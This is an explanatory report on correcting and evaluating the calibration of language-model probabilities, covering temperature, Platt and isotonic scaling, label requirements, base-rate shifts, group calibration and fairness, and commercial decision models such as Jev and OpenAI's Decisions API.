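A developer who cannot retrain a model can correct its probabilities by collecting cases with known classes and fitting a formula that adjusts the probabilities to match those classes better. Fifty to a hundred labelled cases are often enough to remove much of the error. But the correction is only reliable for the same model, prompt and kind of cases, and checking that it worked takes more labels than fitting it.

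### Three corrections

Temperature scaling, introduced earlier, divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax:

p̂ₖ = exp(zₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

The developer tries different values of τ and keeps the one with the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. If the logits of two options are 6 apart, softmax gives the higher one a probability of 0.9975. With τ = 6, the value Gemma 4 31B needed on multiple-choice questions, the difference shrinks to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

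Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs few labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that it can't lower accuracy, because it never changes the top class. But it treats all classes alike, so with two classes it can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. This means it can't correct a model that gives most healthy patients a 60% risk of sepsis.

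Platt scaling adds a second number that can do this. For two classes, the formula is

p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)))

Here a stretches or shrinks the log-odds and b shifts them towards one class. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/τ. With K classes, the developer can fit one scale for all classes and a shift for each, or a scale and a shift for each class (vector scaling, 2K numbers). Matrix scaling lets every class's logit affect every other class and fits K² + K numbers. A bank that sorts enquiries into 77 types would need to fit 6,006 numbers with matrix scaling, which is far too many for a few hundred labels.

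Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled cases by score, and wherever the observed share of correct answers falls from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and gives both their average. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and the second, fourth and fifth are right. The observed shares are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the method merges the second and third and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The number of steps depends on the data, so the curve can take any rising shape. The danger is that a single wrong answer can produce a probability of zero, as the first one does here.

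Circo applied isotonic regression to the 500 injury reports described earlier, which lowered a token probability of 0.85 to 0.61. The unrounded value is 35/57, so this step of the curve is apparently based on 57 reports, 35 of them coded correctly. Its standard error is about 0.06. Circo used the same reports to fit the curve and to obtain the corrected values, and recommends checking the curve on a separate sample before using it in production.

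None of these corrections can add discrimination that the scores lack. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps the cases in the same order, and isotonic regression can only give neighbouring cases the same probability. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* fitted Platt scaling to stated confidences for 22 model-task combinations. The slope was positive every time, so the correction never changed which cases a cut-off could separate. If a model gives every patient a risk of about 0.33, as one did in the pre-test study, the best possible correction gives every patient the base rate.

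### What a given number of labels achieves

Estienne and colleagues tested corrections on text classification with a small instruction-tuned Llama model. They start from Bayes decision theory, the rule of lowest expected loss described earlier, so they judge a correction by its log loss instead of its ECE. The table shows this loss divided by the loss of the best constant prediction, so values above 1 are worse than predicting the base rates for every case.

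| Task | Classes | Labels | Uncorrected | One scale, a shift per class | Fine-tuning, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| News topics | 4 | 32 | 1.49 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| News topics | 4 | 512 | 1.49 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 56 | 2.01 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 896 | 2.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
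| Newsgroup topics | 20 | 80 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Newsgroup topics | 20 | 1,280 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Bank enquiries | 77 | 154 | 2.24 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bank enquiries | 77 | 2,464 | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

In four of the five tasks, the uncorrected probabilities were worse than simply predicting the base rates. A few dozen labels fixed this, and sixteen times as many added little. On film reviews, the correction hardly helped even with 512 labels. The model got about 27% of the reviews wrong, which is a problem of discrimination, meaning that its scores don't separate the classes well enough. Fine-tuning can address this because it changes the scores.

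Temperature scaling alone did clearly worse than scaling combined with shifts. Estienne and colleagues conclude that much of the error came from the model's bias towards some classes, which only a shift can correct. The shift can also change which class is ranked most probable, and on news topics it cut the error rate from about 45% to about 31%.

After fine-tuning, the remaining fault was overconfidence, which a temperature was enough to correct. With 32 labelled film reviews, fine-tuning alone scored 1.00, no better than predicting the base rates, and adding a temperature improved the score to 0.60. The temperature has to be fitted on cases the model has not trained on, because the model already fits its training cases. Estienne and colleagues trained on 70% of the labels, fitted the temperature on the other 30%, and then retrained on all of them, keeping that temperature.

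Other studies suggest similar numbers of labels. In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) used a fine-tuned Llama 2 model for 12 yes/no product classification tasks. The average calibration error fell from 0.070 without correction to 0.063 with 20 labels per task, 0.044 with 50 and 0.038 with 100. These are the best of several variants at each size, so a developer who must choose one in advance should expect a somewhat smaller improvement. Wang and colleagues had about 2,000 to 5,000 labels for correcting the stated probabilities discussed earlier, far more than are needed to fit one temperature. Even so, correction lowered Claude 3's ECE on the six emotions from 7.8% to 3.9% but raised its log loss from 2.11 to 2.30, so it is worth checking both.

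*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of methods. It tested corrections to Laya, an open decision model, on 1,065 synthetic questions grouped by type and number of options. Temperature scaling needed about 10 labels per group to cut the groups' average ECE by more than 35%. Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning (which replaces each score with the observed share in its bin) needed 40, and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling with 40 or more labels per group. With up to 320, its average ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

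Temperature scaling was also generally ineffective in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), where Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression gave similar results. For a prompted model and a few dozen labels, fitting a scale and a shift therefore seems the best default. With a few hundred labels, isotonic regression becomes attractive if the reliability diagram has a shape that a scale and a shift can't fit.

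### Which labels count, and how to check the result

The total number of labels can be misleading, because overconfidence only shows up in the errors. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 labelled answers to mathematics problems reduced calibration error substantially, but that a harder problem set needed fewer labels than the easier ones. The paper's Llama model got 82% of the answers right on one easy set and 35% on the hard one, so 50 random answers would contain about nine errors from the easy set and 32 from the hard one.

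Rare classes cause the same difficulty. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of 500 includes only about ten who have it, and the correction depends on those ten. One remedy is to label more high-scoring cases. This doesn't distort the correction much, because the share of positives at each score stays the same. Selecting cases by their true class does distort it by changing the base rate, which the developer then has to adjust for.

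A correction tends to look better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. On Khan and Misri's questions, isotonic regression had an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it. They then used cross-fitting, splitting the data into five parts and correcting each part with a fit to the other four. Over ten such splits, the average ECE was 0.074.

Confirming a small remaining error takes far more cases than fitting one or two numbers. As an earlier section explained, detecting an ECE of 2% can take more than 10,000. Khan and Misri estimated how large the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could be by chance. For their smallest group, with 25 questions, the 95th percentile was 0.195, so an ECE of 0.15 there would prove nothing. (A later section covers how many cases it takes to prove a very low error rate.)

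### When the base rate changes

Suppose a model gives each patient a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are calibrated in a unit where half the patients have the disease. The hospital then uses the model on a ward where 2% have it. If ill patients look the same in both places, and healthy patients do too, 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy still get the higher score.

| 1,000 patients | Ill, score 0.8 | Healthy, score 0.8 | Share ill at score 0.8 |
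|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ill, 500 healthy | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20 ill, 980 healthy | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |

The model discriminates equally well on the ward, but its score of 0.8 is now more than ten times too high. Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of illness for a patient with features x are

P(ill | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate. If the first factor stays the same and the base rate changes from π to π′, then

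new odds = old odds · [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.8 has odds of 4. If the base rate falls from 50% to 2%, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.0204. Multiplying 4 by 0.0204 gives new odds of 0.082, which is a probability of 0.075. With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one.

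For two classes, this correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −3.9, and no temperature could produce the same correction. It needs no new labels if the hospital knows both base rates. Estienne and colleagues report that they had earlier success estimating the shift for a language model from known base rates alone.

The correction can change which patients the screening programme described earlier acts on. The programme assigns a loss of 20 to a missed patient and 1 to a false alarm, so it acts when the probability of illness is above 0.048. With the uncorrected scores, it would act on all 1,000 patients on the ward, producing 980 false alarms and a total loss of 980. After the correction, the lower score becomes 0.005, so the programme acts only on the 212 patients with the higher score. It then misses four ill patients and raises 196 false alarms, for a total loss of 196 + 4 · 20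 = 276.

The correction depends on cases within each class looking the same in both places. They don't if patients on the ward are at an earlier stage of the disease, or if fraudsters learn to write like ordinary customers. The factor of 4 in the example is then wrong, and the new base rate isn't enough to find the right factor.

The base rate can also change for a reason that the model already accounts for. Suppose sepsis becomes twice as common on a ward because its patients are now older, while the risk at each age stays the same. A model that uses the patients' ages correctly will already give higher probabilities, and the odds correction would raise them a second time. The change in the base rate alone doesn't show whether the model's probabilities already reflect it. Comparing the model's average probability with the new base rate gives a first indication, and a sample of newly labelled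 cases gives a better one.

A policy change alters the classes themselves. If a platform widens its definition of harassment, some messages previously labelled as not harassment now count as harassment. The developer then has to relabel the cases near the boundary and refit the correction.

### New prompts and new models

A correction is specific to one combination of prompt and model. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases from the same domain and prompt template, and expect worse probabilities after changes such as adding examples to the prompt.

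Ma and colleagues tested corrections fitted to one model or problem set on another. A correction fitted to Llama on the easy set improved its calibration on the hard set, but one fitted on the hard set raised its ECE on the easy set by about 0.2. Applying a Qwen model's correction to Llama on the same easy problems raised the ECE by 0.46 with isotonic regression and by 0.66 with the parametric method. Qwen's confidence was almost exactly 1 on nearly every answer, so the fitted curve probably had no data at the slightly lower confidences that were common for Llama.

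Labels from related tasks are also a poor substitute for labels from the task itself. When Hovsepian and colleagues fitted the correction on other product categories, the average error was between 0.068 and 0.102, compared with 0.070 without correction.

Testing on a random split of one dataset can overstate how well a correction will work on new data. In Khan and Misri's study, correcting each group separately lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073 when the fitting and test questions came from the same mixture. When they held out one whole set of questions at a time, it fell only to 0.099. Across 33 versions of the model, the correction helped 31 in the first test but only 21 in the second. They cite a study by Santillana in which a triage model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data changed over time.

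An organisation should therefore keep a few hundred recent labelled cases and run them again after any change to the prompt, the model version or the method of reading the probabilities. This includes changes that look like improvements, since a more accurate model may need a different correction. It also helps to request a fixed version of a commercial model, if the company offers one.

### Calibration within groups

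A single correction can fail even if nothing changes after it is fitted, because the model may be overconfident on some groups of questions and underconfident on others. Laya's confidence was 22 percentage points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised the ECE to 0.173.

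The remedy is to require calibration within every group on a chosen list. When the groups can overlap, as women, patients over 70 and patients with diabetes do, this is called multicalibration. One algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest gap between score and observed frequency, giving more weight to combinations with more cases. It replaces the score for those cases with the observed frequency and repeats until every remaining gap is small. Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap.

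In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied this to answers from Qwen3-8B. After correction by topic, 87 answers about computer security had a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76% and 75% of them were right, so the score looked calibrated. But for 34 of these answers, the model's written reasoning covered several plausible options, and only 50% of those 34 were right, compared with 91% of the other 53. The researchers then added groups based on such features of the reasoning. The table gives the Brier scores on new questions from four question sets.

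| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Unlike the corrections described so far, this one can improve discrimination, because it uses information about a case beyond its score. It also needs more labels. With ten groups, ten score levels in each, and 50 cases for every combination, it would need 5,000 labelled cases. These cases also have to be representative of those the system will be used on.

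A model can be miscalibrated across groups even when the characteristic that defines them is left out of its input. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reconstructed a lender's risk model without race or gender and found that its estimates were still miscalibrated by group. This can happen when groups differ in risk in ways that the other facts about an applicant don't capture. In language models, the census study found similar miscalibration by race, and *Beyond the Final Layer* found much larger errors in languages other than English.

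### Calibration and equal error rates

Many people also want a fair system to make errors equally often in every group, but this generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Suppose a lender refuses applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.8 and approves those with 0.2, and both scores are calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. In this example, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B have the higher score.

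| Group | Share who would default | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| B | 32% | 40 of 680 (6%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

An applicant in group A who would have repaid is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although a score of 0.8 means the same risk in both. To see why, let v be the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. For every defaulter that the lender refuses, it also refuses (1 − v) / v repayers. The share of repayers refused is therefore

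[π / (1 − π)] · [(1 − v) / v] · (share of defaulters refused)

In this example v is 0.8 in both groups. If the share of defaulters refused were also the same, the share of repayers refused would have to differ, because the base rate π differs. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) gives the general result that, when base rates differ, a score can be calibrated within every group and have equal error rates at every threshold only if it classifies every case correctly. This result goes back to a 2016 paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan.

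The lender could equalise one of the error rates by using different cut-offs, but would then refuse some people and approve others with the same risk. Under the cost rule from earlier, the cut-off should be the same for both groups if each error has the same cost in both. The argument for different cut-offs is that people in group A who would have repaid are wrongly refused more often only because others in their group default more often. More data cannot settle this choice. The error rates are also hard to measure. *KAISEN* (2026) notes that, for clinical risk models, the number of positive cases in the smaller group limits how well the share of positive cases caught can be compared between groups.

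Calibration within groups also doesn't guarantee equal treatment of otherwise identical cases. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models assign urgency levels to emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. The two descriptions received different levels in 10% to 44% of pairs, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap in calibration between men and women, measured against actual hospital admissions, was only 0.013. Yet when the levels differed, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. A calibration test would have missed this problem, which is separate from the conflict over error rates. For Gemini 3 Flash, removing name, age and sex from the descriptions reduced the share of pairs with different levels from 11.7% to 0.5%.

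### When the labels are disputed

All these corrections assume the labels are correct. Young and Matthews cite a US healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Correcting such a score against recorded costs would only make it better at predicting costs. Similarly, a language model wrote the labels for Khan and Misri's questions, so their correction matches Laya's confidence to how often it agrees with that model.

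In other tasks there may be no single true label. Suppose a platform has 100 messages, and 60% of reviewers would call each one harassment. If the platform records the majority vote, all 100 messages are labelled "harassment". A model calibrated to these labels should give each message a probability of 1, while a model calibrated to the individual votes should give each 0.6.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this difference on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. For small language models of the BERT type, the temperature that best matched the spread of votes was about two to three and a half times as high as the one fitted to ordinary single labels. Using the single-label temperature worsened the Brier score, measured against the votes, by 0.045 to 0.134. For images of everyday objects, where people rarely disagree,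 it worsened the score by at most 0.003. The largest losses came from a set of sentences on which the models were right only about half the time. None of the models was close in size to current ones.

The right target depends on what the probability will be used for. If a panel decides by majority and its decision is final, the target should be the majority vote. If the platform wants to know how likely a user is to find a message threatening, the target should be the share of people who do. Sepsis and fraud are matters of fact, and votes are only evidence about them. Three doctors who agree can all be wrong, so the labels should come from later test results or an investigation where possible. If reviewers disagree because a policy is unclear, the platform should clarify the policy before fitting anything.

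Dogah recommends collecting several judgements per case, but notes that this is often impractical, for example in clinics with few doctors. One judgement per case is enough to fit a correction to the spread of votes, provided the reviewer is chosen at random and the vote isn't replaced with a majority decision. This is because log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best probability to give is the share of reviewers who would choose the class. Repeated judgements are still necessary to tell whether a score of 0.6 reflects messages that divide reviewers or a model that can't tell clear cases apart.

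## Are models built to return probabilities better calibrated?

Since September 2026, several companies have released decision models, which take a case, a question and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option instead of text. Developers who use them don't have to extract the probabilities themselves, but may still have to correct them. In the tests so far, the commercial decision models have been about as well calibrated as an ordinary open model with a fitted temperature.

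### Jev and the Decisions API

TypeSafe AI, a start-up, released the first of these models, Jev, on 14 September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Users define the possible answers in advance, so Jev can't return anything else. Almeida, the company's founder, concludes that it can't hallucinate, though it can still choose the wrong option.

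Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes its three question types:

- **Noul** (short for Bernoulli) is a yes/no question. Jev returns the probability that a statement is true.
- **Choice** offers a list of options. Jev returns a probability for each one and a separate confidence score.
- **Score** offers numbered levels with descriptions. Jev returns a number somewhere along the scale.

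The first two types give a developer the probabilities needed to apply a cost threshold. A score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 is harder to use on its own, since it could mean that level 2 is nearly certain or that levels 0 and 4 are equally likely.

Calibration also requires a question whose outcomes can be counted. Willison had Jev answer "Good city?" for every city in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it rated Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. There is no observed frequency to compare these ratings with, and Jev gives no reasons that would help a user find out whether the ranking reflects bias.

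Almeida says that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities, and explains this as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". That describes discrimination rather than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 and 50% of the time when its confidence is 0.80 would fit this description, but it is badly overconfident.

According to Almeida, the probabilities come from a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), which rewards honest probabilities, while other methods reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The calibration reward described in an earlier section shows that this kind of training can work. But TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's weights or training recipe, so outsiders can't tell what data RLCD uses or whether it uses a proper scoring rule.

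OpenAI followed within weeks with its Decisions API. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) announced general availability on 22 October, after a public beta. The service uses GPT-6 Luna and, according to OpenAI, answers up to ten times faster than Luna does through the ordinary interface. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, lists three uses that match Jev's question types: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options, and scoring text and images against a rubric. Willison (2026), in *Release*, gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens and notes that, unlike Jev, the service accepts images.

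### An ordinary model with a temperature

Geuter and colleagues used the label readout on four ordinary instruction-tuned models to test whether a good decision model needs a special architecture or training method. JevBench, a public leaderboard that appeared within a week of Jev's release, has published only 231 of its questions, so they built OpenDecisions, a larger test set with a similar mix of tasks. It has 2,352 questions in 23 languages, such as where to route a request or whether a case meets a policy. The two tests rank 14 decision models very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90).

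Their Capability score, adapted from JevBench, is the average of two parts:

Intelligence = 100 · (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Calibration = 100 · (1 − ECE / 0.5)

The first part gives harder questions more weight. For questions with ordered levels, the second part also uses a score that penalises probability placed far from the right level. An ECE of 0.05 gives a Calibration score of 90. Averaging the two parts makes the total hard to interpret, because a system that gives every option the same probability can score nearly full marks for Calibration and close to 50 overall. A proper scoring rule would not have this weakness.

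In the table, the models without fine-tuning use temperatures fitted on separate questions. The last two columns give the average ECE on other public tests.

| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Capability | ECE, six decision datasets | ECE, six knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 71.9 | 88.3 | 80.1 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.9 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 83.5 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
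| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 | 90.5 | 79.0 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 0.064 | 0.033 |

Without fine-tuning, Gemma was only half a point behind Jev, because of the temperatures of 6.0 and 7.2 mentioned earlier. On multiple-choice questions, these temperatures raised Gemma's Calibration score from 58.6 to 84.0, which means its ECE fell from about 0.21 to 0.08.

Geuter and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The 261,561 training questions came from public datasets, language models and programs. For many questions, the target was a probability distribution from a stronger model or from human votes instead of a single right answer. Training minimised ordinary log loss, without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's Capability by 9.4 points, and nearly two-thirds of that gain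 came from accuracy. Longer training kept raising accuracy after calibration had peaked, so a developer who selects the most accurate version may get worse probabilities.

On the six public decision datasets, the systems' calibration errors are too close to show which system is better calibrated. The fine-tuned Gemma had an ECE of 0.062 and Jev had 0.066, but four of the six datasets have 256 questions or fewer, which is too few to reliably detect calibration errors below about 10%. Qwen3.6-27B without fine-tuning had the lowest ECE. On the knowledge tests, fine-tuning cut Gemma's ECE to a third of its previous value, about level with Jev's, but Jev was more accurate (92.9% against 89.5%).

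Geuter and colleagues also tested the closest equivalent to RLCD they could devise. The reward had the same form as the benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. In the version that did best, a wrong answer lost 3 points, so the model should abstain unless its best option has a probability above 0.75. This reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so on its own it favours putting all the probability on one output, and they combined it with log loss in equal parts. When they trained only a final layer on a small Qwen model, ECE was 0.092 with log loss alone and 0.076 with the combination. After temperature scaling, the two figures were 0.094 and 0.092, so the advantage had gone. TypeSafe's method may do better, but there is no sign in this experiment that a developer needs a reward of this kind to match Jev.

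OpenDecisions includes 35 questions whose exact answer probabilities are known. On these, the fitted temperatures lowered Gemma's Capability from 76.3 to 52.5. The sample is tiny, but the drop suggests that a temperature fitted mostly on questions with one right answer may not suit questions where the outcome itself is uncertain.

### Probabilities moved out of the middle

The software that Geuter and colleagues released for running their models replaces any yes/no answer's probability between 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer.

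The likely reason is JevBench's scoring rule, which counts any yes/no answer between 0.2 and 0.8 as wrong. Under that rule, Jev's Capability on OpenDecisions falls from 80.1 to 73.8, while the fine-tuned Gemma's stays the same. The rule resembles benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know". It would count an answer of 0.5 as wrong for whether a fair coin will land heads, even though 0.5 is the correct probability.

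With this change, any threshold between 0.199 and 0.801 gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how this affects decision rules from earlier sections.

| Decision rule | Model's probability | Returned probability | Right decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 0.048 | 0.30 | 0.199 | Treat | Treat |
| Refuse a loan above 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.199 | Refuse | Approve |
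| Send to a reviewer between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.801 | Review | Decide automatically |

The screening programme loses nothing, because its threshold is far below the altered range. The lender approves an applicant with a 45% risk of default. With losses of 5 for a default and 2 for wrongly refusing a loan, the expected loss is 2.25 from approving and only 1.10 from refusing. The third rule fails because no case can reach the reviewer.

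The software is open, so a user can remove this step. With a closed decision model, a histogram of the yes/no probabilities for a few hundred varied cases would reveal a similar gap without labels.

### Ten emotion datasets

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares decision models with the alternatives a developer would realistically consider. The task was to label social media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, and the test set had 12,633 texts from ten public datasets in five languages. The decision models were Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and Strands Decider 2B, an open model built from the same base model as the small general model Qwen3.5-2B. The alternatives were GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-2B and two encoders, which are small language models that read a text and output a score for each class.

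Accuracy here is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions. Jev scored 0.708, the Decisions API 0.707 and GPT-6 Luna 0.706. Piccolo and colleagues trained one encoder separately on each dataset. It scored 0.717 on the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.553 on the others. The second encoder also lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, though less. Results varied widely between datasets. Jev beat the first encoder by 13 points on a German dataset with 1,388 training texts, but lost to it by 18 points on GoEmotions, an English dataset with 24,802.

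The Decisions API matched GPT-6 Luna's accuracy and responded in about a fifth of the time. It also returned a probability for every emotion, whereas Luna's ordinary interface returns at most the probability of the answer it gave. For users of closed models, access to all these probabilities may be the most useful thing decision models provide.

The next table shows calibration before and after temperature scaling. The Brier score here is the sum over all four emotion classes, so a model that gave each class a probability of 25% would score 0.75.

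| System | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, label readout | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, label readout | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |
| Encoder, same dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
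| Encoder, other datasets | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |

Before correction, the decision models were better calibrated than the encoders, but Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with only a label readout, had the lowest ECE. Strands Decider outperformed Qwen3.5-2B, the general model of its own size. Piccolo and colleagues attribute Strands Decider's higher accuracy to its training, which partly used outputs from Qwen3.5-4B, because giving Qwen3.5-2B the same output format did not change that model's accuracy.

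Temperature scaling roughly halved the calibration error of the commercial decision models. Their average fitted temperature was about 1.4, which would lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.89 when there are two options, so their overconfidence was mild compared with Gemma's. After correction, the encoders tested on their own dataset were about as well calibrated as the decision models.

The correction used labels from half of each test set, which someone with a new kind of text wouldn't have. Piccolo and colleagues therefore also applied a temperature from the encoder's original dataset to the others. The encoders then had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12, still worse than the decision models without any correction. Decision models are therefore most clearly useful for a new task with no labels, though even then an ECE of 0.09 is large for any decision with a strict threshold.

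### One output for many populations

In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no training method could make Jev's probabilities right for all its users. Jev has no access to a company's own data, so it gives the same probability to two companies that send it the same text and question, even if the true frequencies differ.

Suppose that half of one company's email is spam and 5% of another's is, and that each type of email looks the same at both companies. If a score of 0.70 is calibrated at the first company, the base-rate correction from the previous section gives 0.11 at the second. If the model returns the same number at both companies, its two errors will add up to at least 0.59.

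The argument is sound, but it applies to any fixed system, including a classifier that a hospital trains on its own patients and then sells to another hospital. It also doesn't show that Jev is miscalibrated for any particular user. The argument is strongest when the text doesn't determine the outcome, as with loan defaults. The text of a message usually does show whether it asks for a refund, so a good model can give a probability close to 0 or 1 at both companies.

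Definitions, like base rates, can differ between users. On GoEmotions, Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 "joy" texts as anger. The dataset's "joy" class combines many finer positive emotions, so Piccolo and colleagues suspect the mismatch comes from a labelling convention that a model can't learn without examples, though they could not confirm this.

Molas also reports posts on X in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. A difference between populations can't explain this error, because the question contains the true probability. One example doesn't show how common such errors are. On the 35 OpenDecisions questions with exact probabilities, Jev had the highest accuracy of nine systems, but accuracy doesn't measure whether its probabilities were right.

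Calibration also seems to depend on the type of question. Molas cites an experiment in which Jev was much better calibrated on yes/no questions than on choice questions about the same problem. Geuter and colleagues fitted Jev a temperature of 1.73 for choice questions, which suggests overconfidence, and 0.69 for yes/no questions, which suggests underconfidence. A developer who uses both types should therefore correct each separately.

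One reply to Molas is that the prompt can describe the population. The two companies would then send different inputs, and the model could in principle give each the right answer. A user can test this without labels by running the same emails twice with different stated base rates. If the stated rate falls from 50% to 5%, the odds of spam should fall by a factor of 19, so a score of 0.70 should drop to about 0.11. A much smaller drop would mean that the model is not fully using the stated rate.

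Models may not pass this test. The coin example suggests that Jev can fail to use a probability stated in the question. The prompts in the census study named the population but not its share of high earners, and many models were still badly calibrated. A company facing a new kind of fraud may not know its base rate. Describing the population takes little effort and removes the logical obstacle, but the resulting probabilities still need to be checked against real cases.

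The stronger reply is to recalibrate locally, as Molas recommends. The emotion results show how much even a single temperature can achieve, but, as with other models, the labels must come from the user's own task. When Geuter and colleagues applied temperatures they had fitted to Jev on other questions, its Capability on OpenDecisions fell from 80.1 to 78.8. Local recalibration solves the practical problem for common classes, but relying on it means accepting Molas's main point that users should treat Jev's outputs as scores until they have checked them.

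### Rare errors and real outcomes

Neither set of tests provides much evidence about decisions where a rare mistake does great harm. Both rely mainly on ECE, which barely changes even when the probability of a rare class is off by a factor of ten, as the first section showed. Fear appears in only one test text in one emotion dataset and two in another, which is too few to check its probabilities.

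Rounding also loses information that no later correction can recover. Piccolo and colleagues found that Jev and the Decisions API return probabilities with only two decimals. When Willison asked the Decisions API whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned 0.0, which could stand for anything below 0.005. If missing a case is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is about 0.001. Risks of 0.0002 and 0.004 would both be returned as 0.0, though only the second is above that threshold.

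The labels also make the tests easier than many real decisions. Language models wrote 1,443 of the OpenDecisions questions, and another 310 are real user requests. Geuter and colleagues kept questions of both kinds only if all or most of a panel of three models agreed on the answer, which removes many of the doubtful cases where intermediate probabilities matter most. One of the three models had supplied training targets for their fine-tuned models, which may favour those models slightly. The emotion labels are human judgements about a text rather than records of later events.

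The hospital comparison in an earlier section did use real outcomes, and the decision model MedJev overestimated the risk of death twelvefold. Jev and the Decisions API might do better on the same patients. But the screening programme starts treatment at a risk of 4.8%, so a twelvefold average overestimate would lead it to treat a large share of the patients it should not treat.

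## How does a system decide when to act alone and when to call a person?

The usual method, selective classification, is to let the system decide the cases in which it is most confident and pass the rest to a person. The developer picks a threshold λ, and the system decides a case only if its confidence in the top class is at least λ. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the two cut-offs of the review zone described earlier replace λ, and the methods below apply to each cut-off. The hard parts are choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate as low as promised and making sure that the person decides the remaining cases better than the system would have.

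### Error rate against coverage

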